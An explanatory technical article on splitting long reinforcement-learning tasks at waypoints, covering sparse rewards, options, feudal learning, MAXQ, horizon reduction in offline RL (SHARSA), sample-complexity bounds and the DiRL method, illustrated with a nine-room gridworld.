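# Splitting long reinforcement-learning tasks at waypoints

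## What waypoints are and which tasks need them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. After each action, the environment returns a number, the reward, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. This works well when rewards arrive often enough to distinguish better behaviour from worse. It often fails on long tasks that give a reward only on completion, because an agent that starts by acting more or less at random may never complete the task.

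A waypoint, often called a "subgoal" in the literature, is an intermediate state or region that the agent must reach on its way to the goal. Waypoints split a long task into shorter stretches that the agent can learn separately.

### A building of nine rooms

Researchers have long used simple buildings to study the problem, since walls and doors make it easy to see where an agent gets stuck. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) uses nine rooms in a three-by-three grid, with the start in the bottom-left room, an obstacle in the room above it and targets in the other corners. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) uses a nine-room building with a trap, which the agent can enter but never leave.

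The next example combines the two. The agent starts in the middle of the south-west room and has to reach the middle of the north-east room. One route runs east into the south room, north through the centre room into the north room, and then east to the goal. The other runs north through the west room into the north-west room, then east to join the first route in the north room. The west room contains a block that the agent must not touch. A one-way door leads from the centre room into the east room, which is directly south of the goal room but has no exit. An agent that enters the east room breaks no rule but can no longer reach the goal. The south-east room has one ordinary door, to the south room, so entering it only wastes steps. If each room is ten steps across, the shortest route takes 40 steps.

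In this building, the *state* is the agent's position, and an *action* is one step north, south, east or west. A *policy* is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities of actions. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt. It is successful if it reaches the target without breaking a constraint, which here means without touching the block. The *horizon* is the number of decisions from the start of the task to its end, which here is at least 40.

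What the agent tries to maximise is a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of the field, write this sum, the return, as

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

where $R$ is the reward at each step and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 on the 40th step is worth $0.9^{39}$, or about 0.016, at the start. The *value function* of a policy gives, for each state, the return that the agent can expect from there on. A close relative, the action value $Q(s,a)$, is the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. An agent that knew the best achievable action values would only have to pick the highest one in every room.

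### What a sparse reward does

Suppose the building pays 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. This is a sparse reward. Q-learning, probably the most widely used way of estimating action values, keeps a table of estimates and corrects one entry after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\alpha$ is a step size. If the table starts at zero, the correction is zero until the agent first reaches the goal, because the reward, the best estimate for the next state and the current estimate are all zero. Even a million steps of wandering don't change the table. Methods that adjust the policy directly do no better, because they change the probability of an action in proportion to the return that followed it, and the return was zero every time. An attempt that ended at the last door before the goal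 gets the same return as one that circled in the start room or walked into the dead end.

When the agent first succeeds, the rule above changes only the estimate for the last step, and later successes carry the information back one step at a time. Dietterich argues in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* that "flat" methods treat all the states as one large search space, so information about future reward has to travel back along the whole path from goal to start, and the length of that path determines how long learning takes.

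Rewarding the agent for getting closer to the goal can work, but Jothimurugan and colleagues point out that poor reward functions can lead an agent to collect reward without achieving the goal. In the nine-room building, a reward for straight-line closeness would draw the agent into the east room, which is one wall away from the goal and has no way out.

### Waypoints, subtasks and the abstract graph

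If the centre room is a waypoint, the task splits into two *subtasks*, start to centre and centre to goal, each with its own start, target and constraints. Both are *reach-avoid tasks*, in which the agent must reach a target region while staying inside a *safe set*, the states it may occupy along the way. The safe set is the whole building except the block. It includes the dead-end room because no rule forbids it, so an agent can satisfy every written constraint and still ruin its chances of reaching the goal.

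A waypoint can be a single state, such as one square on the floor. Where positions are continuous, an agent will almost never hit an exact point, so designers allow a tolerance. Jothimurugan and colleagues count a state as reached when the agent comes within distance 1 of it. A waypoint can also be a region, like the centre room, or a logical condition. In their robot-arm experiments, where the state consists of 25 numbers, the task of moving a block is a sequence of four conditions: the gripper is near the block, the gripper is holding the block, the block is above the table, and the block is at the target location. Even a condition that names no particular place, such as "holding the block", defines the set of states in which it is true, so the same mathematics covers all of these cases.

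An *abstract graph* records how the pieces fit together. Its vertices are regions of states, its edges are reach-avoid subtasks, and each edge carries its own safe set. The edges never form a loop. Without a waypoint, the graph of the nine-room task has two vertices and one edge, Start → Goal. With the waypoint it becomes

Start → Centre → Goal

with "anywhere but the block" written on both edges. A trajectory satisfies the graph if it visits the regions along some path from the first vertex to the last, in order, and if every stretch between two visits stays inside the safe set of the corresponding edge.

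The second graph, which includes the waypoint, is stricter than the first. An agent that goes up the west side, avoids the block and reaches the goal has solved the original task, but it does not satisfy the second graph because it never entered the centre room. A graph can also branch. Jothimurugan and colleagues derive their graphs from a small formal language, SpectRL, in which a user can ask the agent to achieve a condition, to keep another condition true throughout, to do one task after another, or to do either of two tasks. Here, the user could allow the western route again by adding a waypoint in the north-west room as an alternative to the centre room. Their training method, DiRL, looks for the more promising branch.

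If the waypoint had been the north room, it would not have excluded either route, because both pass through that room. Klissarov and colleagues call such places bottlenecks, which are small sets of states that an agent must pass through to reach a larger part of the environment. Their examples are a doorway between two rooms and a key that a video-game player needs to unlock further levels.

The extent of the region also matters. In the building Ambadkar and colleagues describe, the intermediate region overlapped with the trap. An agent could complete the first subtask by stepping into the trap, which made the second impossible. The same would happen here if the waypoint covered both the centre room and the east room.

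### Feudal learning, MAXQ and options

The idea of learning a long task in pieces goes back to the early 1990s. In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton divided a maze into quarters, divided each quarter again, and so on down to single squares. At every level, a controller called a manager set a task for the level below, such as "move south" or "search for the goal here". The lower level earned its reward for carrying out the command, even if the command was a bad one. Low levels could therefore learn to get around the maze even if the agent had never found the goal, which a sparse reward alone would not have taught them. In a 32-by-32 maze, the feudal system was slower than ordinary Q-learning at first and much faster later, though Dayan and Hinton advise care in interpreting these results because they had hardly tuned either system. The feudal system also learned some poor moves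 because of how they had divided the maze, and it had to learn to obey every possible command, including useless ones.

In MAXQ, which Dietterich developed in the late 1990s, a programmer splits the task into a hierarchy of subtasks and the agent learns a policy for each. The programmer gives each subtask a test for whether it is over, a set of permitted actions (which may themselves be subtasks) and a local reward that ranks the states in which it can end. Dietterich's main example is a taxi on a five-by-five grid that has to collect a passenger and deliver them, a task with 500 states. It splits into "get" and "put", which both use a third subtask, "navigate", so the agent has to learn to drive to a given location only once. The learned result is optimal only in a restricted, local sense.

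The most widely adopted formalism comes from the same years. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, looked for the smallest addition to standard reinforcement learning that would allow actions to last for more than one step. Their answer, the *option*, has three parts:

- a start set (the "initiation set"), the states in which the agent may begin the option;
- a policy, which chooses the actions while the option runs;
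- a stopping rule (the "termination condition"), which gives for each state the probability that the option ends there.

Their example is opening a door. The agent can start the option only where there is a door, the policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the option stops once the door is open. The subtask from centre to goal in the nine-room building can be written as an option in the same way. The agent starts in the centre room, follows the policy for that stretch and stops at the goal. In practice the option would also stop when the agent touches the block or after some maximum number of steps, since an agent in the dead-end room would otherwise run it for ever.

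Sutton and colleagues showed the benefit in a grid of four rooms, where a third of all steps went in an unintended direction. They gave the agent two ready-made options per room, one for walking to each of its two hallways, and computed values by repeated sweeps over all the states, with a reward at a goal in one of the hallways. With single steps, correct values spread outward from the goal by one cell per sweep, and after two sweeps most cells still had a value of zero. With the hallway options, correct values spread room by room and covered the whole grid in two sweeps. Sutton and colleagues describe this as a particularly favourable case because the goal was at the end of an option. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could not solve the planning task, and the agent needed single steps as well. The options also got the agent to the goal much sooner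 in trial-and-error learning, even on the first attempt. However, the agent was given these options, so the experiment doesn't show how much training it would take to learn them.

That cost grows with the number of subtasks if each needs its own policy. A *goal-conditioned policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, can be used for several subtasks because it chooses an action $a$ based on both the current state $s$ and the target state $g$. One neural network can then handle both halves of the nine-room task, with the centre room as the target first and the goal afterwards, and what it learns about doors in one half may carry over to the other.

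### When a task needs a waypoint

Some tasks contain waypoints by their nature. Jothimurugan and colleagues include one in which the agent must visit the top-left room and then return to the start. The agent has to keep track of whether it has already passed this waypoint, because that determines whether it should go up or down when it is halfway along the route. A policy based only on the current position therefore cannot solve the task.

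A good policy for the trip to the north-east room, by contrast, needs no waypoint, since single actions are always enough to express an optimal policy, as Klissarov and colleagues note. The waypoint is there to help the agent find such a policy. Whether the agent needs that help depends on the task's *learnability*, meaning whether a given algorithm reaches a required success probability on the task, and with how much experience.

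Learnability in this sense can be measured. Jothimurugan and colleagues fix a success probability and count the steps of experience an algorithm takes to reach it. Ambadkar and colleagues instead fix the number of training steps, for instance at 80,000 or 100,000, and measure the success rate. They train a policy for each edge of the graph, run it 1,000 times and compare the proportion of successes with a deliberately strict threshold of 99%. Both measurements depend on the task, the algorithm and where in the start region the attempts begin, so neither can show that a task is unlearnable in general.

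Ambadkar and colleagues inserted a waypoint near the middle of a route through several rooms that one policy could not learn reliably, and the success probability rose from 20% to 90%. Waypoints help much less on a task that the agent can already learn in one piece, and Klissarov and colleagues warn that discovering a good way to split a problem can take more experience and computation than solving it whole. The case for waypoints is therefore strongest when direct training stalls at a low success rate. A success rate of exactly zero is harder to improve. Ambadkar and colleagues compute their waypoints from successful trajectories, so their method had no data for placing a waypoint when one of the learning algorithms they tested never completed certain edges of a hundred-room task.

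## Why shorter subtasks are easier to learn

Long tasks are hard to learn for three reasons, which usually occur together. An agent that acts at random hardly ever reaches a distant goal. The agent's estimates of future reward accumulate errors as they propagate back from the goal to the start. And the right action depends on the goal in a more complicated way when the goal is far away. Waypoints can help with all three problems, but for different reasons and under different conditions.

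### Finding the goal by chance

In a combination lock with 20 steps, an agent chooses between one right and one wrong action at each step. A wrong action ends the attempt and sends the agent back to the beginning. An agent that guesses gets all 20 actions right with probability $1/2^{20}$, so its first success takes $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 attempts on average.

A waypoint after the tenth step splits the task into two halves. An agent that guesses completes each half with probability $1/2^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024, so it needs 2 × $2^{10}$ = 2,048 attempts on average to complete both. That is about 500 times fewer than without the waypoint, because the attempts needed for each half add up (1,024 + 1,024) instead of multiplying (1,024 × 1,024). A waypoint away from the middle saves less.

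This only works if the agent can begin practising the second half at the waypoint. An agent that starts every attempt at the first step and keeps guessing still needs 20 correct guesses in a row. In a simulator, the experimenter can place the agent at the waypoint. Otherwise, the agent has to learn the first half, which requires some signal that it has reached the waypoint (Zhai and colleagues have analysed such intermediate rewards). It then has to use what it has learned to get to the waypoint before it starts guessing. If the learned first half works only 90% of the time, a tenth of the attempts never reach the second half, and the expected number of attempts for that half rises from 1,024 to about 1,140.

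The saving is so large because every mistake in the lock sends the agent back to the start. In a straight corridor, a wrong step only takes the agent back one square. A random walker that starts against the end wall needs 40² = 1,600 steps on average to move 40 squares down the corridor. Two separate corridors of 20 squares take 400 steps each, so splitting the corridor only halves the effort. The nine-room building falls in between, since the agent can undo most wrong steps but not the one into the dead-end room.

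### Errors that build up in the value estimates

The agent can still fail even if it already has recordings of every action in every state of the lock and so doesn't have to explore. Q-learning corrects each estimate towards a target that includes its estimate for the next state, which is called bootstrapping. If the estimate for the second-to-last state is slightly wrong, the error passes into the estimate for the state before it, which adds its own error, and so on back to the start.

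Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, isolated this effect with locks of 256 to 4,096 states. Every step cost 1 point until the agent reached the end, so the true value of a state was minus the number of steps remaining. The recordings covered all the states evenly, which ruled out exploration as a cause of failure. Park and colleagues trained two versions of DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. One used the ordinary target, which looks one step ahead. The other added up the rewards of 64 recorded steps before it relied on an estimate:

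$$R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \cdots + R_{t+64} + \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+64}, a')$$

In the longest lock, a value passes through about 4,096 successive estimates from the end to the start with the one-step target, but only 64 with the 64-step target. If each estimate added an error of 0.05 in the same direction, the value at the start would be off by about 205 with the one-step target and 3.2 with the 64-step target.

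The one-step version's success rate fell faster as the locks got longer. Its estimates were much further from the true values than the other version's, and the errors grew with distance from the end. This problem didn't show up in the training error, because both versions matched their own targets about equally well. A larger network, a lower learning rate and slower target updates helped little or not at all.

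The 64-step version had favourable data, because each run of 64 actions in its recordings was either entirely right or entirely wrong. The one-step version did worse on those recordings, so Park and colleagues gave each version the data that suited it. In ordinary recordings, a run of 64 actions mixes good and bad ones, and the sum of its rewards reflects both.

A waypoint shortens the chain of estimates in a similar way to a 64-step target. When the first half of the lock is a separate task, its values only have to propagate back from the waypoint.

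### Why distant goals make the policy harder to learn

Even with perfect values to learn from, a network would still have to fit the goal-conditioned policy $\pi(a \mid s, g)$. In the nine-room building, the best first step towards the north-east room depends on where all the doors are, which one is one-way and where the block is. For the south room, it depends only on where the start room's east door is. Park and colleagues therefore consider splitting the policy into a high-level policy $\pi^h(w \mid s, g)$, which chooses a waypoint $w$, and a low-level policy $\pi^\ell(a \mid s, w)$, which chooses an action that leads there.

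Discounting adds to the difficulty because it gives good and bad actions almost the same return when the goal is far away. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and the goal 40 steps away, a step in the wrong direction, which adds two steps to the path, lowers the return from 0.0164 to 0.0133. With a target 10 steps away, the same mistake lowers it from 0.387 to 0.314. The difference in return is about 24 times as large for the nearer target, so an estimation error is much less likely to hide it.

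### Four hard tasks and a billion recorded steps

Park and colleagues then tested whether enough data would solve these problems. They used offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings, without practising. Their four tasks come from, or extend, OGBench, a collection of simulated robot tasks. In one, a robot arm moves up to eight cubes to given positions. In two others, the arm presses buttons to solve the puzzle "Lights Out", with 20 or 24 buttons. In the fourth, a humanoid robot walks through a giant maze. For each task they generated up to one billion transitions (single recorded steps), about 1,000 times the usual amount. The recordings came from scripts that moved random cubes, pressed random buttons or walked to random places, regardless of the goals the agent would face later.

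Even with a billion transitions, none of the four standard methods ever solved the cube task or got above 20% on either puzzle. The recordings probably did not cause these failures, because the same methods generally improved with more data on versions with two cubes or 16 buttons, where the recordings came from the same scripts.

Larger models did not solve the problem either. Park and colleagues trained SAC+BC, which combines value learning with a penalty for straying from the recorded actions, using networks of up to 591 million parameters, 35 times as many as in the original runs. The largest took eight days to train. Success rates rose somewhat on some tasks, then levelled off or fell. Transformers also helped on some tasks but usually performed well below the methods that shorten the horizon. Using ten value networks instead of two made almost no difference, and larger batches and training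 for five times as long helped only in the maze. Park and colleagues acknowledge that an even larger network, trained more slowly, might still have worked, but they lacked the resources to try it.

Their own method, SHARSA, shortens both the chain of value estimates and the reach of the policy. It works as follows:

1. Cut the recordings into segments of $n$ steps, with $n$ = 50 for the cubes and the maze and 25 for the puzzles. The last state of a segment serves as the waypoint for the first.
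2. Train the high-level policy to imitate the recordings. Given a state and a final goal, it proposes states that the recorded agent might have reached $n$ steps later.
3. Train the low-level policy in the same way. Given a state and a waypoint, it proposes the action that the recorded agent took.
4. Learn a value $Q^h(s, w, g)$ for heading from $s$ to waypoint $w$ when the final goal is $g$. Its target is the sum of the rewards in the segment plus the estimated value of continuing from the segment's end:

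$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \gamma^i r(s_{t+i}, g) + \gamma^n V^h(s_{t+n}, g)$$

5. To act, draw 32 waypoints from the high-level policy, keep the one with the highest $Q^h$, and take the action that the low-level policy proposes for it.

Drawing candidates and keeping the best worked better than the usual technique, which adjusts a proposal in whatever direction raises its value. When Park and colleagues tried the usual technique in step 5, results got worse, especially on the puzzles, where a button is either on or off and there is no slightly better state to move towards. A variant, double SHARSA, also draws 32 candidate actions and picks among them with a second value function.

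The table gives success rates in per cent with 100 million transitions.

| Method | What it shortens | Eight cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons | Humanoid maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC+BC | nothing | 0 | 19 | 14 | 36 |
| SAC+BC with $n$-step targets | value estimates | 0 | 71 | 21 | 91 |
| Imitation | nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Imitation with waypoints | policy | 26 | 6 | 4 | 27 |
| SHARSA | both | 36 | 96 | 64 | 53 |
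| Double SHARSA | both | 22 | 94 | 72 | 68 |

The first two rows use the same networks and training objective except for the length of the target, so the jump from 19% to 71% on the smaller puzzle is good evidence that the chain of estimates was the obstacle there. The two imitation methods don't estimate values, so the rise from 0 to 26% on the cubes must come from splitting the policy. This is the best evidence in the study that distant goals are a problem for the policy itself. Which difficulty matters more evidently depends on the task. In the maze, longer targets alone did better than either version of SHARSA.

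SHARSA does not fully solve the tasks. With a billion transitions instead of 100 million, its success rate on the cubes fell from 36% to 21%, and nearly all of its successes came from one of the five test goals. No method reached one of the goals in the 24-button puzzle with any size of dataset. The experiments also used exact positions instead of camera images and left out some goals that required the agent to generalise beyond its data. Park and colleagues add that SHARSA assumes the recorded behaviour is close to optimal within each short segment, and that two levels only reduce the build-up of errors. In a long enough task, the chain of segments is itself a long horizon.

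### What a distant goal reveals about the next action

SHARSA trains its low-level policy only on targets within a few dozen steps. This limit matters because training a policy on distant goals can make it worse at reaching nearby ones, as Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) found in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*.

Hindsight relabelling is the usual way to train a goal-conditioned policy from recordings. The algorithm takes a recorded state and action, picks a later state from the same trajectory, and treats that state as if it had been the goal. To measure the effect of picking goals from nearer or further ahead, Zhou and colleagues gave each trained policy a perfect planner, which supplied waypoints at a fixed distance along an optimal route. All the policies faced the same tasks and the same nearby targets, and differed only in the goals they had trained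 on.

Policies trained by imitation got much worse as the training goals moved further away. Policies that also used learned values declined less, though how much less depended on the algorithm. Some policies did well even though their training included some distant goals, so distance alone doesn't explain the pattern. Zhou and colleagues therefore replaced 25, 50 or 75% of the training goals with unrelated states from the dataset, and performance declined for every algorithm.

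Their explanation is that a distant goal says little about which action to take now. Suppose that half of the recorded attempts in the nine-room building set off east from the start and half set off north, and that all of them end in the north-east room. A learner that knows where the recorded agent was ten steps later, in the south room or in the west room, can tell which way it went. That is one bit of information about the first action. A learner that knows only that the agent ended in the north-east room has learned nothing about it. Zhou and colleagues proved that this holds in general. If $I$ is the information that a later state gives about the current action, beyond what the current state already gives, then

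$$I(A_t; S_{t+k} \mid S_t) \;\ge\; I(A_t; S_{t+k'} \mid S_t) \quad \text{for } k' > k$$

provided that both the recorded behaviour and the environment depend only on the current state. The information strictly falls when trajectories that began with different actions merge later on. This happens when an agent corrects a mistake, or when it can do things in several orders. Three cubes, for example, can go to their places in six orders that all end in the same arrangement.

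The theorem concerns what the data contain at each distance. It does not by itself imply that a network trained on distant goals will neglect nearby ones. To support that claim, Zhou and colleagues measured how strongly a policy's action responds to small changes in its inputs. Policies trained on more distant goals responded less to the goal and more to the current state, even when the goal was nearby. This sensitivity is a local measure, not an estimate of $I$, but it changed in the direction the explanation predicts.

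They then tried to repair the damage with a method they call Sobolev bootstrapping. It first trains a "teacher" policy on nearby goals only. A second policy, for distant goals, learns to choose the actions the teacher would choose on the way to a waypoint, and to react to small changes in the state as the teacher does. Compared with copying only the teacher's actions, this raised success from 40% to 57% with two cubes, from 4% to 30% with three and from 26% to 41% on a 16-button puzzle. Success was only 3% with four cubes, and 15% on a 9-button puzzle where an ordinary method without waypoints reached 95%.

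Zhou and colleagues also ran SHARSA on OGBench's standard datasets, which are far smaller than the ones it was designed for. It solved 5% of the two-cube tasks and 2% of the three-cube tasks, while a standard method with no waypoints had scored 40% and 3%. They adapted SHARSA's settings themselves, and more tuning might have raised its scores, but the result suggests that its advantage depends on large datasets.

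The planner experiment implies more generally that giving an agent good waypoints when it acts may not help much if it has trained mainly on distant goals. The agent needs to train on targets about as far away as the waypoints will be.

### Bounds on the experience needed

Some tasks are easier still to learn because the same subtask occurs many times, like "navigate" in Dietterich's taxi task. *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2026) summarises a theorem by Wen and colleagues (2020) that limits the regret, the reward an agent loses while it is still learning. For a task with repeated sub-problems, the bound depends on the number of states in one sub-problem instead of the number in the whole task. In a building of nine identical rooms with 100 squares each, that means 100 instead of 900. However, the result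 is an average over environments drawn from a prior belief, and the algorithm doesn't learn a separate policy for each sub-problem, so the theorem shows the value of repetition more than that of waypoints.

Jonsson and colleagues analysed an algorithm that does learn policies for the subtasks, and learns how to sequence them at the same time. It is called HBPI-UCRL. It pools its experience from all the rooms into one set of counts of which action led where. From these it works out an optimistic policy for each subtask (such as "leave by the north door") and then an optimistic order in which to use them. It runs an episode, updates the counts and stops once it can guarantee that its policy is good enough. For tasks with a sparse reward, meaning here that neither the whole task nor any subtask ever pays more than 1 in total, the number of episodes it needs is at most of the order

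$$\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{S\,A\,H_{\text{top}}^2\,H^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $S$ is the number of states in one subtask (the squares of one room) and $A$ is the number of actions.
- $H$ is the number of decisions in one subtask and $H_{\text{top}}$ is the number of subtasks in a row, so an episode lasts $H_{\text{top}} \times H$ steps.
- $\varepsilon$ is the permitted shortfall in value compared with the best policy that uses these subtasks.
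- $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. One of these contains $\delta$, the permitted probability that the guarantee fails, and the formula applies when $\delta$ is small.

The corresponding bound for the same kind of algorithm without subtasks is multiplied by the number of rooms, so with nine rooms, the bound for HBPI-UCRL is one ninth as large. For tasks with more frequent rewards, the bound for HBPI-UCRL is smaller only if the number of rooms exceeds $H^2$, which means more than 100 rooms for ten-step subtasks.

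Both formulas are upper limits, so comparing them does not prove that the ordinary algorithm needs more episodes. Jonsson and colleagues therefore tested both algorithms in buildings with between 4 and 324 small rooms. The number of episodes before HBPI-UCRL stopped grew roughly with the square root of the number of rooms. It grew much faster for the ordinary algorithm, which became too slow to run at 121 rooms. In the smallest buildings, HBPI-UCRL took longer to guarantee its answer, although it had found a good policy sooner.

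The theorem holds only under strict conditions. Someone has to supply the division into subtasks, and an action must have the same effects in every room, so a building whose rooms contain different obstacles does not qualify. A policy that is almost optimal for a subtask must also end in almost the same place as the optimal one and collect almost the same reward for the whole task. Suppose a room has two exits, and the subtask gives a reward of 1 for the correct exit and 0.99 for the wrong one. A policy that always takes the wrong exit loses only 0.01 but leaves the agent in a different room. The condition rules out such cases because the agent could come arbitrarily close to solving every subtask without making progress on the whole task. In all the examples that Jonsson and colleagues know to satisfy this condition, the optimal policy for each subtask always ends in one particular state.

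### When short segments hide what matters

Shortening the horizon can also remove information the agent needs. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) presents three small tasks in which a learner restricted to fixed-length segments cannot find the best policy, however much data it has.

One example is a chain of states with two actions, "greedy" and "patient". Both move the agent one state along, but the greedy action gives a reward of 1 and the patient action gives 0. Taking the greedy action even once sets a hidden switch that sends the agent into a trap at the end of the chain, with a penalty of $M$. Suppose the chain has four choices and $M = 10$. A learner that adds up only the rewards from the four choices scores the greedy policy at 4 and the patient policy at 0, so it chooses the greedy one. Over the whole episode, the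 greedy policy's total is 4 − 10 = −6 and the patient policy's is 0. Increasing $M$ can make this mistake arbitrarily bad, and more data doesn't help, because the sum the learner maximises leaves out the penalty.

In the other two tasks, the first action determines whether the agent receives a reward at the end, but the learner sees only segments that begin after that action and stop before its consequences appear. The segments look the same whichever action came first, so the learner can't tell from them which first action is better.

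These examples are a fair warning about methods that judge a segment only by what happens inside it, but they do not apply to every method that uses short segments. The 64-step targets and SHARSA both add an estimate of what follows the segment. If the state includes the switch, that estimate can carry the penalty back to the greedy action, though errors can accumulate along the way. Nidadala and Guthi ask for evidence that the segments still contain enough to tell good policies from bad ones, and say they do not argue against shortening the horizon as such.

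Unlike an arbitrary cut, a waypoint also lets its designer specify the condition in which the agent must arrive. In the chain, if the waypoint is "last state, with the switch off", only the patient policy completes the first subtask. If the waypoint is just "last state", both policies complete it. The agent will then learn to arrive with the switch on if the subtask also includes the rewards along the way.

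## Training a policy for each subtask and joining them

Once a designer has split a task, the agent needs a policy for each subtask, and each policy has to stop somewhere the next one can take over. DiRL, the training method of Jothimurugan and colleagues, starts with a written task and produces the whole chain of policies.

### DiRL step by step

DiRL builds the abstract graph mechanically from a task written in SpectRL. A condition to achieve becomes an edge from the start to a target region. A condition to maintain shrinks the safe set of every edge. If one task follows another, DiRL draws edges from the final regions of the first graph to the first targets of the second. If the user allows a choice between two tasks, DiRL merges their start vertices.

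This graph contains no information about the environment, such as which walls have doors. DiRL finds that out by training. It trains a policy for an edge $e$, runs the policy many times to estimate its success probability $P(e)$, and gives the edge the cost

$$c(e) = -\log P(e)$$

An edge that always succeeds has a weight of zero, and the weight grows without limit as the success probability approaches zero. Adding the weights along a path corresponds to multiplying the success probabilities, so the path with the lowest total weight has the highest product of probabilities. DiRL looks for this path with a version of Dijkstra's algorithm, which always continues from the unexplored vertex with the lowest total weight from the start.

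Suppose the agent in the nine-room building may go through either the centre room or the north-west room. With invented success rates, the search could run as follows:

1. DiRL trains the two policies that leave the start. The one to the centre room succeeds 90% of the time (cost 0.105). The one to the north-west room has to get past the block and succeeds 80% of the time (cost 0.223).
2. The centre room is cheaper to reach, so DiRL trains the policy from there to the goal. It succeeds only 60% of the time, because the agent often strays through the one-way door. The whole route costs 0.616.
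3. The north-west room is now the cheapest unexplored vertex. DiRL trains the policy from there to the goal, which succeeds 95% of the time. This route costs 0.274.
4. The goal is now the cheapest vertex left, so the search ends. DiRL returns the two policies on the north-west route, which together succeed 76% of the time, compared with 54% for the route through the centre.

If the policy from the centre room to the goal had reached 95%, that route would have had a cost of 0.157, less than the cost of just reaching the north-west room. DiRL would then have stopped without training the fourth policy. In this lazy training, DiRL trains a policy only when the search needs its cost, and never trains the same edge twice.

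In principle, each policy can learn from a reward of 1 for safely reaching the next region. But Jothimurugan and colleagues used rewards in their experiments that rise as the agent gets closer to the region and fall when it breaks a constraint, so their results don't show how well DiRL would work with sparse rewards.

### Practising from the states that the previous policy delivers

The policy for the second subtask could be trained from starting points anywhere in the waypoint region, but the agent will arrive in only part of that region. On the route through the centre room, the first subtask ends as soon as the agent enters that room through the south door. A policy trained only from the north side of the room may perform badly when it starts in that doorway. For a robot, the state also includes its speed, its grip and the position of every object nearby, so an arrival can differ from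 the training starts in many more ways.

DiRL therefore trains each policy from states that the earlier policies reach. It runs the finished policies from the start of the task, keeps the runs that reach the region, and records the state in which each run first enters it. Jothimurugan and colleagues call the resulting distribution of states the *induced distribution*. DiRL has to train the policies along a path in order, because the third policy's starting states aren't known until the second policy is trained.

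This procedure assumes that practice can restart from any state the agent has seen. In a simulator, that usually means saving and reloading the state. Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, ran each finished robot skill 500 times, saved the complete simulator state at each success, and started the next skill from a random one of these states. They also had to match the arm controller's internal target to the reloaded position, because a mismatch disturbed the first step and could destabilise training.

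When the agent can't jump to a saved state, as with a physical robot, Jothimurugan and colleagues suggest running the earlier policies from the start each time and trying again if they fail to reach the region.

Mehta, Habibian and Losey, in *Waypoint-Based Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation Tasks*, use a similar scheme. To open a drawer, the robot arm tries positions for the first waypoint until it has learned which ones earn the most reward, such as those at the handle. It then freezes what it has learned and repeats that movement at the start of every attempt while it searches for the second waypoint. An existing controller moves the arm between waypoints, so the arm only has to learn where to put them. In six simulated tasks and two real ones, this generally took fewer attempts than two standard methods. The method needs a reward that scores every stage correctly. If the arm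 has to approach the handle from above but the reward only measures distance to the handle, the arm will put the waypoint in the wrong place.

### How success probabilities multiply

Let $P_1, \dots, P_k$ be the success probabilities of the policies along a path $\rho$, each measured from the states that the previous policies deliver. Jothimurugan and colleagues proved that

$$\Pr[\text{the agent completes the task}] \;\ge\; P_1 P_2 \cdots P_k = e^{-c(\rho)}$$

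where $c(\rho)$ is the total cost of the path. The product is the probability that the first policy succeeds, times the probability that the second succeeds given that the first did, and so on. The true probability can be higher because the agent may also satisfy the task in a way that this calculation doesn't count, for example by happening to follow another branch of the graph.

Long chains need very reliable policies. If each of ten policies succeeds 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of the time. For the chain to succeed 95% of the time, each policy has to succeed about 99.5% of the time. Even the strict 99% threshold of Ambadkar and colleagues gives only 90% over ten subtasks.

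The result also depends on testing each policy from the states it will start in when the chain runs. Suppose all ten policies succeed 95% of the time from the states they practised on, but the last nine succeed only 85% of the time from the states where the agent actually arrives. The chain then succeeds 22% of the time.

DiRL can miss the best path despite the guarantee. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the best path when edge weights are fixed, but in DiRL the weight of an edge depends on how the agent got there. Suppose two routes lead to the same waypoint. The first succeeds 95% of the time but leaves a robot facing a wall, and the next policy then succeeds only 50% of the time. The second succeeds 90% of the time and leaves the robot well placed, so the next policy would succeed 95% of the time. DiRL keeps the first route because it is more likely to reach the waypoint, which gives an overall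 success rate of 48% instead of 86%. Jothimurugan and colleagues therefore call the search order a heuristic. They also point out that DiRL follows one plan from each region, although the best plan may differ between states in the same region.

### The 2021 experiments

Jothimurugan and colleagues tested DiRL on five tasks of increasing length in a simulated building of 16 rooms. In each segment of a task, the agent had to reach the diagonally opposite room by way of one of the other two corners, while avoiding obstacles. The shortest task was half a segment long and the longest was four segments.

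They compared DiRL with five other methods, most of which also learn from a formal task description. None of the others got beyond one segment, while DiRL learned all five tasks, even when many doors were blocked. The experience it needed to reach a given success probability grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges in the graph, as one would expect if every subtask takes about the same amount of practice.

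The most informative comparison is with R-AVI, which was given the same regions and graph as DiRL and also plans a route through them, but still failed on the longer tasks. Jothimurugan and colleagues attribute this to R-AVI training every policy repeatedly, with different starting states each time. If they are right, success depends on the order of training as well as on good waypoints.

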